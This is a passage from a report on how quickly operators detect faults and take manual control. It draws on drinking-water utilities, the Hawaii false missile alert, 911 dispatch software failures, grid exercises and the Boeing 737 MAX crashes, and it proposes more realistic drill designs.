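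The programme's time targets concern endurance. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to maintain critical services for three months while isolated. CISA uses "weeks to months", and the July guidance uses "an extended period". iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* attributes the three-month figure to the July guidance, but it comes from the earlier document. Neither Australian document limits how many minutes staff may take to isolate a system, stop a wrong action or start dosing by hand, so a utility could meet the three-month target and still be too slow to prevent an overdose.

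The three-month target is also meant to prompt planning. An agency official told iTnews that a business might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would force it to work out which systems it really needs. The agency cannot enforce the target.

Staffing may be the hardest part of prolonged manual operation. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If manual operation needs two people at a time, the plant needs at least nine. A utility with four operators could perhaps get through Minot's 16 hours, but it could not last three months without outside help or fewer manual tasks. A three-hour weekday drill would not reveal the shortage, so the utility should also draw up the rota it would use.

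### Utilities with no night shift

The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with small staffs. At a small utility, the night operator may be asleep at home until a sensor alarm rings her phone, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026). She may be able to handle a single fault from her laptop in a few minutes.

Isolation takes that option away. The first step of the example plan cuts off remote staff, and complete isolation may also stop alarms from reaching the operator. A utility that isolates itself to keep attackers out could therefore lengthen both its cue delay and its override latency for ordinary faults. It needs somebody on site during the isolation, or a separate alarm. This could use a data diode, which lets data out of a network but not in. According to the July guidance, diodes can keep some data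 flowing during isolation if experts install them correctly. The operator would still get her alarm, but would have to drive to the plant to act on it.

The drive gets longer when many sites fail at once. In July 2026 utilities shut down control computers and sent staff out to work the equipment by hand. Suppose that one on-call operator has to visit six wells and pumping stations. The first is 20 minutes from her home, the others are 15 minutes apart, and each needs ten minutes of work:

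Time until the last site is under control = 20 + (6 × 10) + (5 × 15) = 155 minutes

If a second operator, also living 20 minutes from their first site, took half the sites, it would be 80 minutes. The order of the visits also matters, and the utility can set it beforehand by working out how much time each site allows.

The worst failure is one that disables the alarm. If the last person leaves at 5 p.m. and the next arrives at 7 a.m., nobody may know about it for 14 hours. An inexpensive protection is for the plant to send a signal every 15 minutes to a separate service, which calls the operator if a signal doesn't arrive. Trygar also recommends local automation at each critical process, such as float switches that stop a pump when a tank is full, and testing it at least twice a year. Local automation keeps working when the central system fails, which gives the operator time to get there.

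Small utilities often count on neighbouring utilities for help. Trygar tells them to keep their mutual aid contacts up to date, which is good advice for a lightning strike, but mutual aid is less reliable when an attack hits 30 systems in two days and the neighbours need their own staff. The Australian Signals Directorate also expects operators to compete for suppliers and repair firms in a crisis. A small utility should therefore run at least one drill at night with only its own on-call operator, and start timing while the operator is still at home.

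## Emergency alerts, dispatch centres and large exercises

A false public warning reaches phones within seconds, and nobody can recall it the way an operator can hold overdosed water in a tank by closing a valve. The sender has to reach the same people again to tell them that the danger isn't real.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency sends its warnings through a gateway that belongs to FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, and equipment at phone companies and broadcasters passes them on automatically. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reconstructed the morning's events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates those companies.

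The alert began with a drill. The night supervisor wanted to test the day staff without notice at the shift change, when responding would be difficult. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night staff and was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day staff, pretending to be the US military, and played a recording. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill".

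The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard only that sentence. He picked the live missile alert from a menu that also held the test messages, and the software showed the same "are you sure" prompt that it used for tests. The FCC could not interview him, so it could not judge his account. His colleagues had understood that it was an exercise, but his agency did not require anyone to check an alert before it went out. The agency had also run six missile drills in the previous eight days, far more than normal, according to KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*.

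The correction came 38 minutes after the alert. The table divides those minutes into stages using Wiley's times, except for the time of the first call to FEMA, which comes from the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report, *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018).

| Interval | Minutes | What happened | Stage and likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
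| 8:07–8:08 | 1 | Nobody in the watch centre knew that a live alert had gone out | Cue delay; the software barely distinguished live alerts from tests |
| 8:08–8:12 | 4 | The director told the governor and the military that the alert was false; staff cancelled it | Recognition, decision and execution of the cancellation |
| 8:12–8:26 | 14 | Staff phoned counties and broadcasters and posted on social media | Decision; no procedure for a false alert |
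| 8:26–8:31 | 5 | A first call to FEMA went unanswered, staff met, and a second call got through | Decision; doubt about the right type of message |
| 8:31–8:45 | 14 | A deputy chief wrote and sent the correction | Execution; no template |

The cue was the alert tone on the officer's own phone at 8:08. Recognition was quick, since the director was informing the governor a minute later. But the officer did not respond when told to cancel the alert, and a colleague had to step in, according to a state investigation reported by Alabama Public Radio (2018).

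Cancelling stopped further broadcasts and kept the alert off phones that had been switched off or out of range, but it did not remove the message from phones that had already shown it or generate an all-clear. The override latency was therefore 4 minutes to the cancellation and 37 minutes to the correction. The relevant figure is 37 minutes because the safe state is a public that knows no missile is coming. Some people found out sooner, because the agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20 and the governor shared it at 8:24. He said he could not share it earlier because he did not know his Twitter password.

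Hawaii did not need FEMA's permission to correct the false missile alert. Staff told the inspector general that they knew this but wanted advice on the type of message because the original alert had been so serious. Only five minutes passed between the first call to FEMA and the deputy chief starting to write the correction, while the intervals before and after add up to 28 minutes. The timeline does not show what each person was doing between 8:12 and 8:26, so the wish for advice may have delayed the correction before anyone called FEMA. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*). The state's own review found the same gap in its wider plan, according to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*.

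The agency later wrote a correction template, which could save most of the last 14 minutes. With a template and a rule to use it, staff could have sent the correction with the cancellation, about five minutes after the alert. The agency also decided that two officers must validate every alert and test, and that supervisors must know about drills in advance. It asked its software vendor to separate tests more clearly from live alerts, and it suspended missile drills.

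Requiring a second officer to approve an alert does more for safety than correcting a false one faster would. People panicked as soon as their phones sounded, so no correction could have prevented all the harm. But if the rule also applies to corrections, the agency must always have a second officer available, or the rule will lengthen the time to override.

Some agencies had no way to cancel an alert. The inspector general reports that Monterey Park, California, sent a live message when it meant to send a test, using software that had no cancel function. FEMA had recommended this function to vendors since 2015 but had not required it. After the inspection, FEMA agreed to make it a requirement in its agreements with the authorities that send alerts.

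### When a dispatch centre loses its software

Emergency call centres rely on computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software that records each call and passes it to police, fire or ambulance crews. If CAD fails, the override is to stop using it and send crews another way, such as by paper and radio, through a backup system or through a neighbouring centre.

A crash is easy to notice. In October 2026, dispatchers in Oakland, California, saw their computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system freeze and display an error message, and the centre rerouted its calls, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026).

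In July 2023, a power cut on a Thursday afternoon disabled both the phones and the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system at Oakland's 911 centre. The centre received no incoming calls for less than ten minutes, according to the City of Oakland's *Mayor Thao, Councilmembers Announce $2.5 Million Commitment Toward 911 Improvement Plan*. By then the city had redirected callers to the county sheriff's centre while its own dispatchers moved to another building. NBC Bay Area reported that CAD stayed down for nearly 26 hours. KTVU's *Oakland 911 dispatch services fully restored, but failures previously predicted* describes delays on the Friday. The system failed again on Saturday from about 8 a.m. until shortly before 11, according to Local News Matters. Call takers wrote down each call and carried the note to a dispatcher.

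The ten-minute figure measures how soon callers could reach somebody. The override latency for dispatch itself would be the time until a dispatcher first sent a police car from a handwritten note, which the figure does not measure.

Working on paper also reduces how many calls a centre can handle. Suppose that a centre receives 60 calls an hour and that each occupies a dispatcher for three minutes with CAD and five minutes without it:

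Dispatchers needed with CAD = 60 × 3 / 60 = 3

Dispatchers needed on paper = 60 × 5 / 60 = 5

A centre with four dispatchers copes easily on a normal day. Using paper, the four can handle only 48 calls an hour, so if 60 calls arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 12 an hour even if they switch to paper instantly. A centre that plans to fall back on paper therefore also has to plan for extra staff.

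### Baltimore, 24 June 2025

A failure is more dangerous if dispatchers believe their messages are getting through. On the evening of 24 June 2025, police officers in Baltimore restrained Dontae Melton, who appeared to be in a mental health crisis, and asked their dispatchers for an ambulance. The times come from the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026).

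| Time | Minutes since first request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:48 p.m. | 0 | Officers ask for an ambulance |
| 9:55 | 7 | They ask again; the dispatcher confirms both requests but has no arrival time |
| 10:12 | 24 | They report that Melton is unresponsive and ask for another request |
| 10:19 | 31 | Their sergeant asks for an update |
| 10:22 | 34 | He tells dispatch that no ambulance has come |
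| 10:27 | 39 | The officers drive Melton to hospital themselves |

Dispatchers told the officers that they had sent the requests, but the fire department, which runs the ambulances, never received them because the computer-aided dispatch system was malfunctioning. Melton died at the hospital, which was less than five minutes away, according to CBS News' *A mom says failures in Baltimore's 911 system led to her son's* (2026). The medical examiner attributed his death to a combination of drug intoxication, overheating and restraint, so it is uncertain whether an ambulance would have saved him.

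The request at 9:55 could have prompted the dispatcher to check with the fire department, since seven minutes had passed and the dispatcher still had no arrival time. A phone or radio call would have revealed that the department knew nothing of the case. An officer later suggested driving to the nearest firehouse to ask, but the sergeant refused. If a rule had required the dispatcher to call the fire department whenever it did not acknowledge a request within a minute, the dispatcher would have discovered the failure at about 9:49.

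If 9:55 counts as the cue, the officers took 32 minutes to replace the ambulance with their own car. They spent about three of those minutes on an earlier attempt to lift Melton into a car, which the sergeant stopped because he thought the journey was unsafe. The dispatch centre's own latency is unknown. State law limits the attorney general's investigators to examining police conduct, and their account does not establish when CAD failed or when dispatchers began working by hand. The radio archive is also missing a 30-minute span of transmissions, according to EMS1. To learn from a failure, a dispatch centre needs a log that keeps recording when its main systems fail.

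Baltimore's computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, then about 20 years old, failed several times in 2025. The city's chief information officer told a council hearing in 2026 that it had not failed so far that year, but replacing it would probably take several years. Until it is replaced, dispatchers' ability to notice a failure and work around it remains an important protection.

Calls can also disappear before they reach CAD. CBS News reports that call takers in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, realised they were not receiving calls when they should have been. A separate program still showed the callers' numbers, so staff phoned or texted them back. In the Bronx, about 1,700 of 5,659 calls to a centre connected between 3:13 and 10 a.m. on 18 August 2026, but operators could not hear the callers, according to *New York City 911 System Missed 1,700 Calls Due To Software Update*, a second-hand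 account by belmolis. If the account is right, this affected 30% of calls. A single silent call may look accidental, so a centre needs an alarm on the proportion of silent calls as well as their number.

### Choosing a fallback and coming back from it

A backup CAD system keeps the work closest to normal. In January 2024, technicians near Portland, Oregon, found a fault early on a Wednesday after routine patching of a system that four dispatch centres share. All four used the backup until noon on Thursday, and Clackamas County's *Local CAD system service for 9-1-1 dispatchers restored* (2024) reports no effect on the public. Without the backup, the centres could not have helped each other much, because all four had lost the same software. The Arizona Daily Star reports that a software failure in Pima County, Arizona, forced dispatchers onto paper cards, while another centre in the same building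 carried on because it used different software.

A neighbouring centre can answer calls quickly but may have to pass them back. When LakeComm, a large centre north of Chicago, lost its emergency lines for about an hour in January 2026, a centre in Arlington Heights answered the calls and relayed them to LakeComm's dispatchers by radio. The Lake and McHenry County Scanner (2026) reports delays in the emergency response. A drill should therefore time each call until a crew receives it, because a neighbour that answers promptly may still be unable to pass the call on.

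Returning to CAD can take as much care as leaving it. After a ransomware attack in 2023, Dallas checked about 1,900 police and fire devices before reconnecting them to the dispatch system, according to Pseftis in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*. Pima County's dispatchers had to enter their paper calls into the computers afterwards. If a centre restores CAD while crews are still out on paper calls, the screen may show them as free and a dispatcher could send them somewhere else, so staff should enter the open calls first. Oakland's second failure, the morning after CAD came back, is a reason to keep the paper cards on the desks for at least another day.

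### What the largest exercises count

National tests and exercises involve far more people than any drill at a single plant. The numbers they publish mostly describe equipment or attendance.

On 27 September 2017 FEMA and the FCC tested the Emergency Alert System, which carries warnings over broadcast, cable and satellite. More than 95% of participating companies received the test message and nearly 92% passed it on, both higher shares than in 2016 (Fowlkes, 2018, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*). The system had more than 25,000 participants. With 25,000 taking part, those shares would mean that fewer than 1,250 missed the message and a little over 2,000 failed to pass it on. The results show that such a test can measure both receipt and relay, but they are too old to serve as today's failure rates.

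Every two years NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American power grid, runs an exercise called GridEx. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations, including the US and Canadian governments and gas and telecommunications companies, took part in the seventh GridEx in November 2023. They had two days to work out how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Senior managers and officials also held a tabletop exercise. Among other things, they recommended better coordination between governments and industry and options for keeping voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

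The American Public Power Association (2025) reports that more than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise on the 20th. The scenario again combined cyber and physical threats. MRO's *GridEx VIII* (2025) reports that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%. NERC published its lessons from the exercise in March 2026, and the American Public Power Association describes them as recommendations and observations.

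| Exercise | Published numbers | Published judgements |
|---|---|---|
| National alert test, 2017 | Share of companies that received and relayed the message | Improvement in most areas |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | People and organisations taking part | Communication links, energy markets, coordination between governments and industry |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Organisations taking part, growth since 2023 | Crisis response and recovery |

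There is no known public figure from either GridEx for how long a participant took to disconnect a faulty control system or run a substation by hand. Participants also knew the dates long beforehand. PJM's *2025 Grid Exercise VIII* (2025), a set of slides from a large American grid operator, announced the dates ten months ahead. Such an exercise can still reveal an outdated phone list or a plan that two utilities understand differently.

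### Delivery and public response are different clocks

Hawaii's false missile alert would have done well in a delivery test. All four national phone carriers passed it on within seconds, and so did most broadcasters. The rest had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. The official correction took 38 minutes, according to Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii's False Missile Alert*. Almost all of that time passed before anyone sent the correction, and a delivery test would have missed it because it starts timing only when a message is sent.

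Better delivery can make a false alert more harmful. If the alert reaches 99% of phones instead of 90%, more people panic, and staff have no more time than before to correct it.

Studies of how the public responds start still later, when the message arrives. They can show how many people noticed a warning and how soon they took shelter. For a false alert, the useful measure is how long people take to notice and believe the correction, which is part of the settling time. FEMA designed its gateway so that the president could warn the country within 10 minutes of a national emergency, but no matching target is known for withdrawing a false warning.

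An agency can measure its override latency without sending anything to the public. McGinnis recommends regular tests in a closed environment such as FEMA's test laboratory. A trainer could issue a false alert there and time the staff from the first alert tone until the correction leaves the system. The test would also show whether the software can cancel a message and whether the second officer is within reach.

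### Why more organisations take longer

Each additional organisation adds a call that somebody has to answer. In Hawaii, the first call to FEMA went unanswered, which added four minutes. When the second call got through, everyone on the line agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds, so most of the delay came from trying to reach someone.

Authority can require several such calls. Pseftis, writing about police agencies, divides it among the commander, who activates manual procedures, the technology staff, who isolate or reconnect computers, and the owner of a facility, who approves changes to its physical processes. Suppose that an operator needs all three and that each answers the first call nine times out of ten:

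Chance that all three answer = 0.9³ = 0.73

In about one in four cases, at least one call goes unanswered. If each retry takes four minutes, as in Hawaii, an operator with ten minutes to respond to a fault could lose almost half of that time before anyone has discussed what to do. The organisation can reduce this delay by deciding in advance which actions the operator may take alone, and by naming a deputy for each person whose approval is still required.

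The calculation is optimistic because it treats the calls as independent, when in an emergency many people phone at once. Calls from worried residents jammed the lines of Hawaii's agency while its staff tried to spread the correction, and some callers could not get through. The FCC's recommendations after the alert included backup communication lines and priority services for official calls. A drill with one plant and a quiet phone line cannot test these measures.

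Large exercises could measure this part of the override latency better than any other method, because the other organisations actually take part. An observer at each organisation would need to record when a request arrived, when somebody with authority saw it and when the answer went out. Comparing the three times would distinguish delays caused by a busy line from those caused by a slow decision, which need different remedies.

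## Correcting drill times for surprise, trust and lost practice

In drills at the second waterworks, operators took a median of 12 minutes to recognise the caustic soda fault and decide what to do. They knew that something was about to go wrong. On an ordinary shift they would have no such warning, and the same alarm might have been false the last three times it sounded. The table shows how a drill can differ from a real event and how each difference probably affects the measured time.

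| In the drill | In a real event | The drill time is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Operators are waiting for a fault | Nearly every shift passes without one | Too short (recognition) |
| They know or can guess the scenario | Several faults could explain the alarm | Too short (decision) |
| A full day crew is present | One person is on shift or on call | Too short (all stages) |
| A needless stop costs nothing | It interrupts the supply and has to be explained | Too short (decision) |
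| Operators explain each step to an observer | Nobody asks them to | Too long (decision and execution) |
| They walk, and complete every form | They may run, and do the paperwork later | Too long (execution) |
| Only the minimum crew may help | Colleagues nearby may join in | Too long (all stages) |

A drill can also slow recognition by leaving out real clues. An operator at a training screen can't smell chlorine or hear that a pump has stopped. Drill times can therefore err in either direction, and a plant that adds time to every stage may lengthen an execution time that was already too long.

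### Expected and unexpected hazards

The effect of surprise is simplest in braking. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, published in 2000, put typical braking times at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who know they will have to brake. Drivers reacting to an ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, take about 1.25 seconds, and those surprised by something entering the road take about 1.5 seconds. At 72 km/h, a surprised driver travels about 15 metres farther before braking than one who expects to brake.

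Here surprise does no more than double the time, because the driver's response is the same in each case. Where people first have to work out what is wrong, surprise can also make them do the wrong thing. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in a 2013 study, which the journal's publisher summarised in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. All 18 responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

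The pilots had learned the responses but had little practice in recognising when to use them. Geven described recognition as a separate skill that people have to learn. A waterworks that always starts its overdose drill with the same alarm may be training its operators to respond to that alarm, and they could fail to recognise an overdose if the first sign were a customer's phone call.

*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is the reflex that follows a sudden bang or flash, and surprise comes from an event that violates expectations. A loud alarm may startle an operator for a few seconds, which hardly matters if she has 45 minutes. Surprise can delay her much longer, because she has to give up her first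 explanation of what is happening. Hancock and colleagues also expect unexpected events to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves, so operators will have fewer chances to learn from them.

### The four-second assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their pilots responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle at which the air met the wing. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily.

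Pilots could move the stabiliser back (trim it) with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim, and then trim by hand.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses. In a flight simulator, engineers made the stabiliser move at the same rate and for the same duration as MCAS would have moved it. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise this, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

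The test reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also triggered warnings that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude, and Boeing's test pilots faced none of this. Boeing had counted on the trim wheel's movement as a sign of the fault, but the shaker's noise may have kept the accident pilots from hearing the wheel turn.

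Boeing rated the failure "major", the second lowest of four levels, partly because it expected pilots to react within four seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. A higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis and made it hard to justify relying on one sensor. The four seconds probably come from FAA guidance on testing autopilots, which allows at least one second for the pilot to recognise a failure and, in most phases of flight, at least three more before the pilot starts to recover. These minimum delays prevent manufacturers from assuming implausibly fast reactions in tests, but they do not show how long a slow crew takes.

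Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes an internal email from that November in which an employee wrote "The reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the risk rating. The US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had noted the result in at least six internal documents, but found no evidence that the company had told the FAA or its customers. The slow response was a reason to test more pilots, though a single response doesn't establish a typical time.

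Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard for this change in a motion simulator and the rating stayed the same, but Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not rerun its safety assessments for the revised software.

### What the crews faced

Three crews met the fault in service. The Ethiopian entry rests on the preliminary accident report, which the NTSB used.

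| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Trimmed against MCAS several times, then used the cutout switches | Landed at its destination |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 (same aircraft) | Trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times and never used the cutout switches | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Used the cutout switches after MCAS had acted twice, but with the aircraft still out of trim | Crashed, killing 157 people |

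The first crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, even though an engineer had told them before take-off about earlier instrument trouble. The captain then flipped the cutout switches, flipped them back to see what would happen, and returned them to cutout when the problem came back almost at once.

On the next day's flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted. Takeover time is measured to the first deliberate input, and by that measure he easily met the four-second assumption. But pulling back did not stop MCAS. He held altitude for several minutes by trimming, then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

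The Ethiopian crew flipped the right switches. In this report's terms, they had carried out the override but the process had not reached a safe state, because the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was apparently working again, and MCAS acted once more. A drill that stopped the clock when the crew flipped the switches would have counted this response as a success.

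Few pilots could have practised for the fault, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training. The House committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older model, and that a simulator requirement could have cost the company nearly $400 million.

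The NTSB recommended that manufacturers, when predicting how pilots will respond to a failure, consider every alert the failure could cause. A waterworks can apply this by simulating the cause of a fault and letting its effects follow. To simulate a stuck acidity sensor, for example, the trainer should freeze the sensor's signal and let every display, alarm and controller respond to it.

### Trust and lost practice

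An operator who has watched a controller work well for years has good reason to trust it and little reason to check it often. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation (how much of a task the machine does) affects the people who supervise it. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also worsened people's performance when the automation failed and reduced their situation awareness, their knowledge of what the system is doing and will do next. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

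In a 2020 paper, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged how far this result applies. They looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Many laboratory experiments use students and simplified tasks, so the difference could come from experience, teamwork or the richer displays of a real control room. A plant that automates its dosing should therefore time its operators before and after the change rather than assume they have become slower.

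Herrmann defines over-trust as relying on an AI system more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust as relying on it less than warranted. Over-trusting operators take longer to recognize a fault because they explain away its early signs. Under-trust causes needless checks and stops. New systems that predict equipment failures often give false alarms at first. Herrmann describes an operator who, with a spare ready, ignores a warning about a pump to find out whether the prediction is right. That is a sensible way to adjust her trust to the evidence, as long as the pump's failure would be harmless.

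Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, among the ways people can lose control of AI in infrastructure. Their review classifies such risks but does not time operators. A plant with an AI assistant can measure the effect by having the assistant give a plausible but wrong explanation in some drills and no explanation in others, then comparing the times.

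Lack of practice affects some skills more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that pilots who fly with automation keep their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. How well they keep the thinking skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. If the same holds at a waterworks, an operator who hasn't practiced for a year will still know how to turn a pump's switch to "hand", but may struggle to work out the right dose. A walk-through that times only the switch would miss any delay in working out the dose.

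Two inexpensive measurements can reveal such problems. In some drills the trainer can freeze the screens without warning and ask the operator for the current dose, the tank level and what the controller is about to do. The works can also record when each operator last ran the process by hand. If decision times rise with the time since then, operators need to practise more often.

### Why operators hesitate to stop a process

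In a drill, an operator can close the outlet valve as soon as she suspects a fault. In service, a needless stop may interrupt the supply, spoil a batch or bring an awkward meeting with her manager. It can be reasonable for her to wait until she is more certain. A simple model shows how long:

Stop when p > C / (C + H)

Here p is the chance that the fault is real, C is the cost of a needless stop and H is the harm if a real fault continues. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and carrying on has an expected harm of p × H, so the two are equal at this threshold. The model leaves out the option of stopping later but is good enough to show the effect.

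Suppose that when the alarm at the second waterworks sounds, there is only a 30% chance of a real overdose. Checking a second sensor takes three minutes and raises the chance to 70% if the reading agrees. A hand sample takes another 25 minutes and can raise it to 99%.

| How bad a needless stop seems, compared with the harm | Threshold | When she decides to stop |
|---|---|---|
| It costs nothing, as in a drill | 0% | At the alarm |
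| A tenth as bad | 9% | At the alarm |
| Equally bad | 50% | After 3 minutes |
| Nine times as bad | 90% | After 28 minutes |

An operator who has twice been in trouble for shutting down the plant, and has never seen a real overdose, may behave as if a needless stop were nine times as bad as sending overdosed water to customers, though nobody would say it is. With five minutes for execution, she would use 33 of her 45 minutes even if she noticed the alarm immediately and made no mistakes.

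The waterworks can reduce the disruption from stopping and make it easier for operators to see. Closing the outlet valve does no damage as long as the downstream reservoir has water, so the alarm screen could show how many hours of supply remain. An operator who reads "9 hours" next to the valve control has much less reason to wait for a hand sample. A reversible override also helps because it lets operators test a diagnosis, as the Lion Air captain did when he turned the cutout switches back on. At the waterworks, operators should run such a test only with the outlet valve closed.

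Authority to override matters as much as the interface. If an operator needs a supervisor's approval to close a valve, the supervisor's reluctance adds to her own. A written rule can allow any operator to close the valve on a single alarm, but managers have to honour the rule when the alarm turns out to be false, because staff will learn more from how a manager treats the first needless stop than from the rule's wording.

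Operators can also stop the plant too readily. If they do so at every brief change in a sensor reading, managers may withdraw their permission to stop it. The plant should therefore count needless stops as well as slow ones.

### Designing a more realistic drill

A works can remove much of the difference between drills and real events by changing how it runs them.

1. Vary the cue. The overdose can begin with an alarm, an odd trend, a customer's complaint or a hand sample that contradicts the screens. The correct action stays the same, so the times show how much the operators depend on one familiar signal.
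2. Vary the fault behind the cue. If every high reading in a drill means an overdose, operators learn to skip the diagnosis. In some runs the sensor should be wrong and the dose correct.
3. Include false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 20 runs are false and an operator stops the plant in all 5. Her fast times in the other 15 then come from stopping at everything, which she would be unlikely to do in service.
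4. Hide the date. Staff can know that a drill will take place within the next two months without knowing the shift.
5. Use the real crew at a bad time, such as at night, at a shift change or during other work.
6. Make a needless stop cost something. The operator should have to phone the person she would really phone and write the report she would really write.
7. Keep the clock running until the process would be safe. The Ethiopian crew's experience shows why the right switch is not enough.
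8. Record each person's first attempt separately. Later attempts benefit from practice, as they do in takeover experiments, and a real fault will usually be a first attempt.

The works should then compare the results with its own logs, which will contain hundreds of ordinary alarms even if they have no record of a real overdose. If operators acknowledge the alarm within 30 seconds in drills but the logs show a median of four minutes on night shifts, the drills understate the night-time delay by about three and a half minutes. The alarms compared must have similar priority, since people are rightly slower to answer unimportant ones.

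Logs help only if staff write down what happened. After the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The airline treated the problem as a routine fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. The crew had shown that recognising the problem could take minutes instead of seconds, but nobody who could have acted on this learned of it in time. A utility should ask for the same five timings after a near miss as after a drill.

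### Keeping surprise drills safe

Surprise drills can cause accidents, like the false missile alert in Hawaii. Someone in charge on each affected shift therefore has to know about the drill beforehand, and so do any outside organisations that might respond, such as the fire service.

The trainer should surprise the operator without creating a real fault. He can feed a false reading to the operator's screen while the controller keeps using the true one, and post an observer at the valve to intercept the command before anything moves. This works only if the operator can still see real alarms from the rest of the plant. If the false reading cannot be kept separate from the real controls, the trainer should use a simulator and accept that the operator will know it is a drill. Nobody should surprise people working on live electrical equipment or handling chemicals.

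Everyone involved needs a phrase that ends the drill at once, and the observer should use it if a real fault occurs. An on-call operator who believes a town's water is at risk may drive too fast, so the observer can stop her at her front door and add a travel time measured on another night at normal speed.

Frequent surprise drills also risk teaching operators to assume that an alarm is only a drill. If a works runs six a year and has a real overdose once in ten years, 60 of every 61 such events are drills, so that assumption will be right 98% of the time. Staff should therefore treat every alarm as real until the observer says otherwise, and the works should run only as many surprise drills as it needs for measurement and practice.

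Even a well-run surprise drill can't fully reproduce a real emergency. The operator may suspect a drill when she sees an observer at the valve, and no ethical drill can make her believe for long that people are being poisoned.

### Why there is no universal correction factor

The evidence does not provide a fixed number by which to multiply every drill time. In Green's figures, surprise roughly doubles a driver's braking time. Boeing's test pilot took more than two and a half times the assumed four seconds. The Lion Air crew that landed safely took 55 times the assumed four seconds to understand the problem, though this comparison is rough because the four seconds end when the pilot reacts. The crew on the next flight never identified the problem, so no factor would have been large enough. A formal meta-analysis of research on unexpected events might have produced a common figure, but Hancock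 and colleagues judged that one was not possible.

A works can measure its own difference. Suppose that the second waterworks, whose announced drills gave a median of 12 minutes and σ = 0.7, adds surprise drills with varied cues and gets a median of 18 minutes and σ = 0.9. The time-reliability formula, with 40 minutes available, gives:

| | Announced drills | Surprise drills |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 min | 18 min |
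| 95th percentile | 38 min | 79 min |
| Chance of deciding too late | 4% | 19% |

The median has risen by half. Multiplying the announced 95th percentile by the same factor of 1.5 would give 57 minutes, which is 22 minutes too short, because surprise has delayed the slowest responses most. The engineers should use the surprise times directly.

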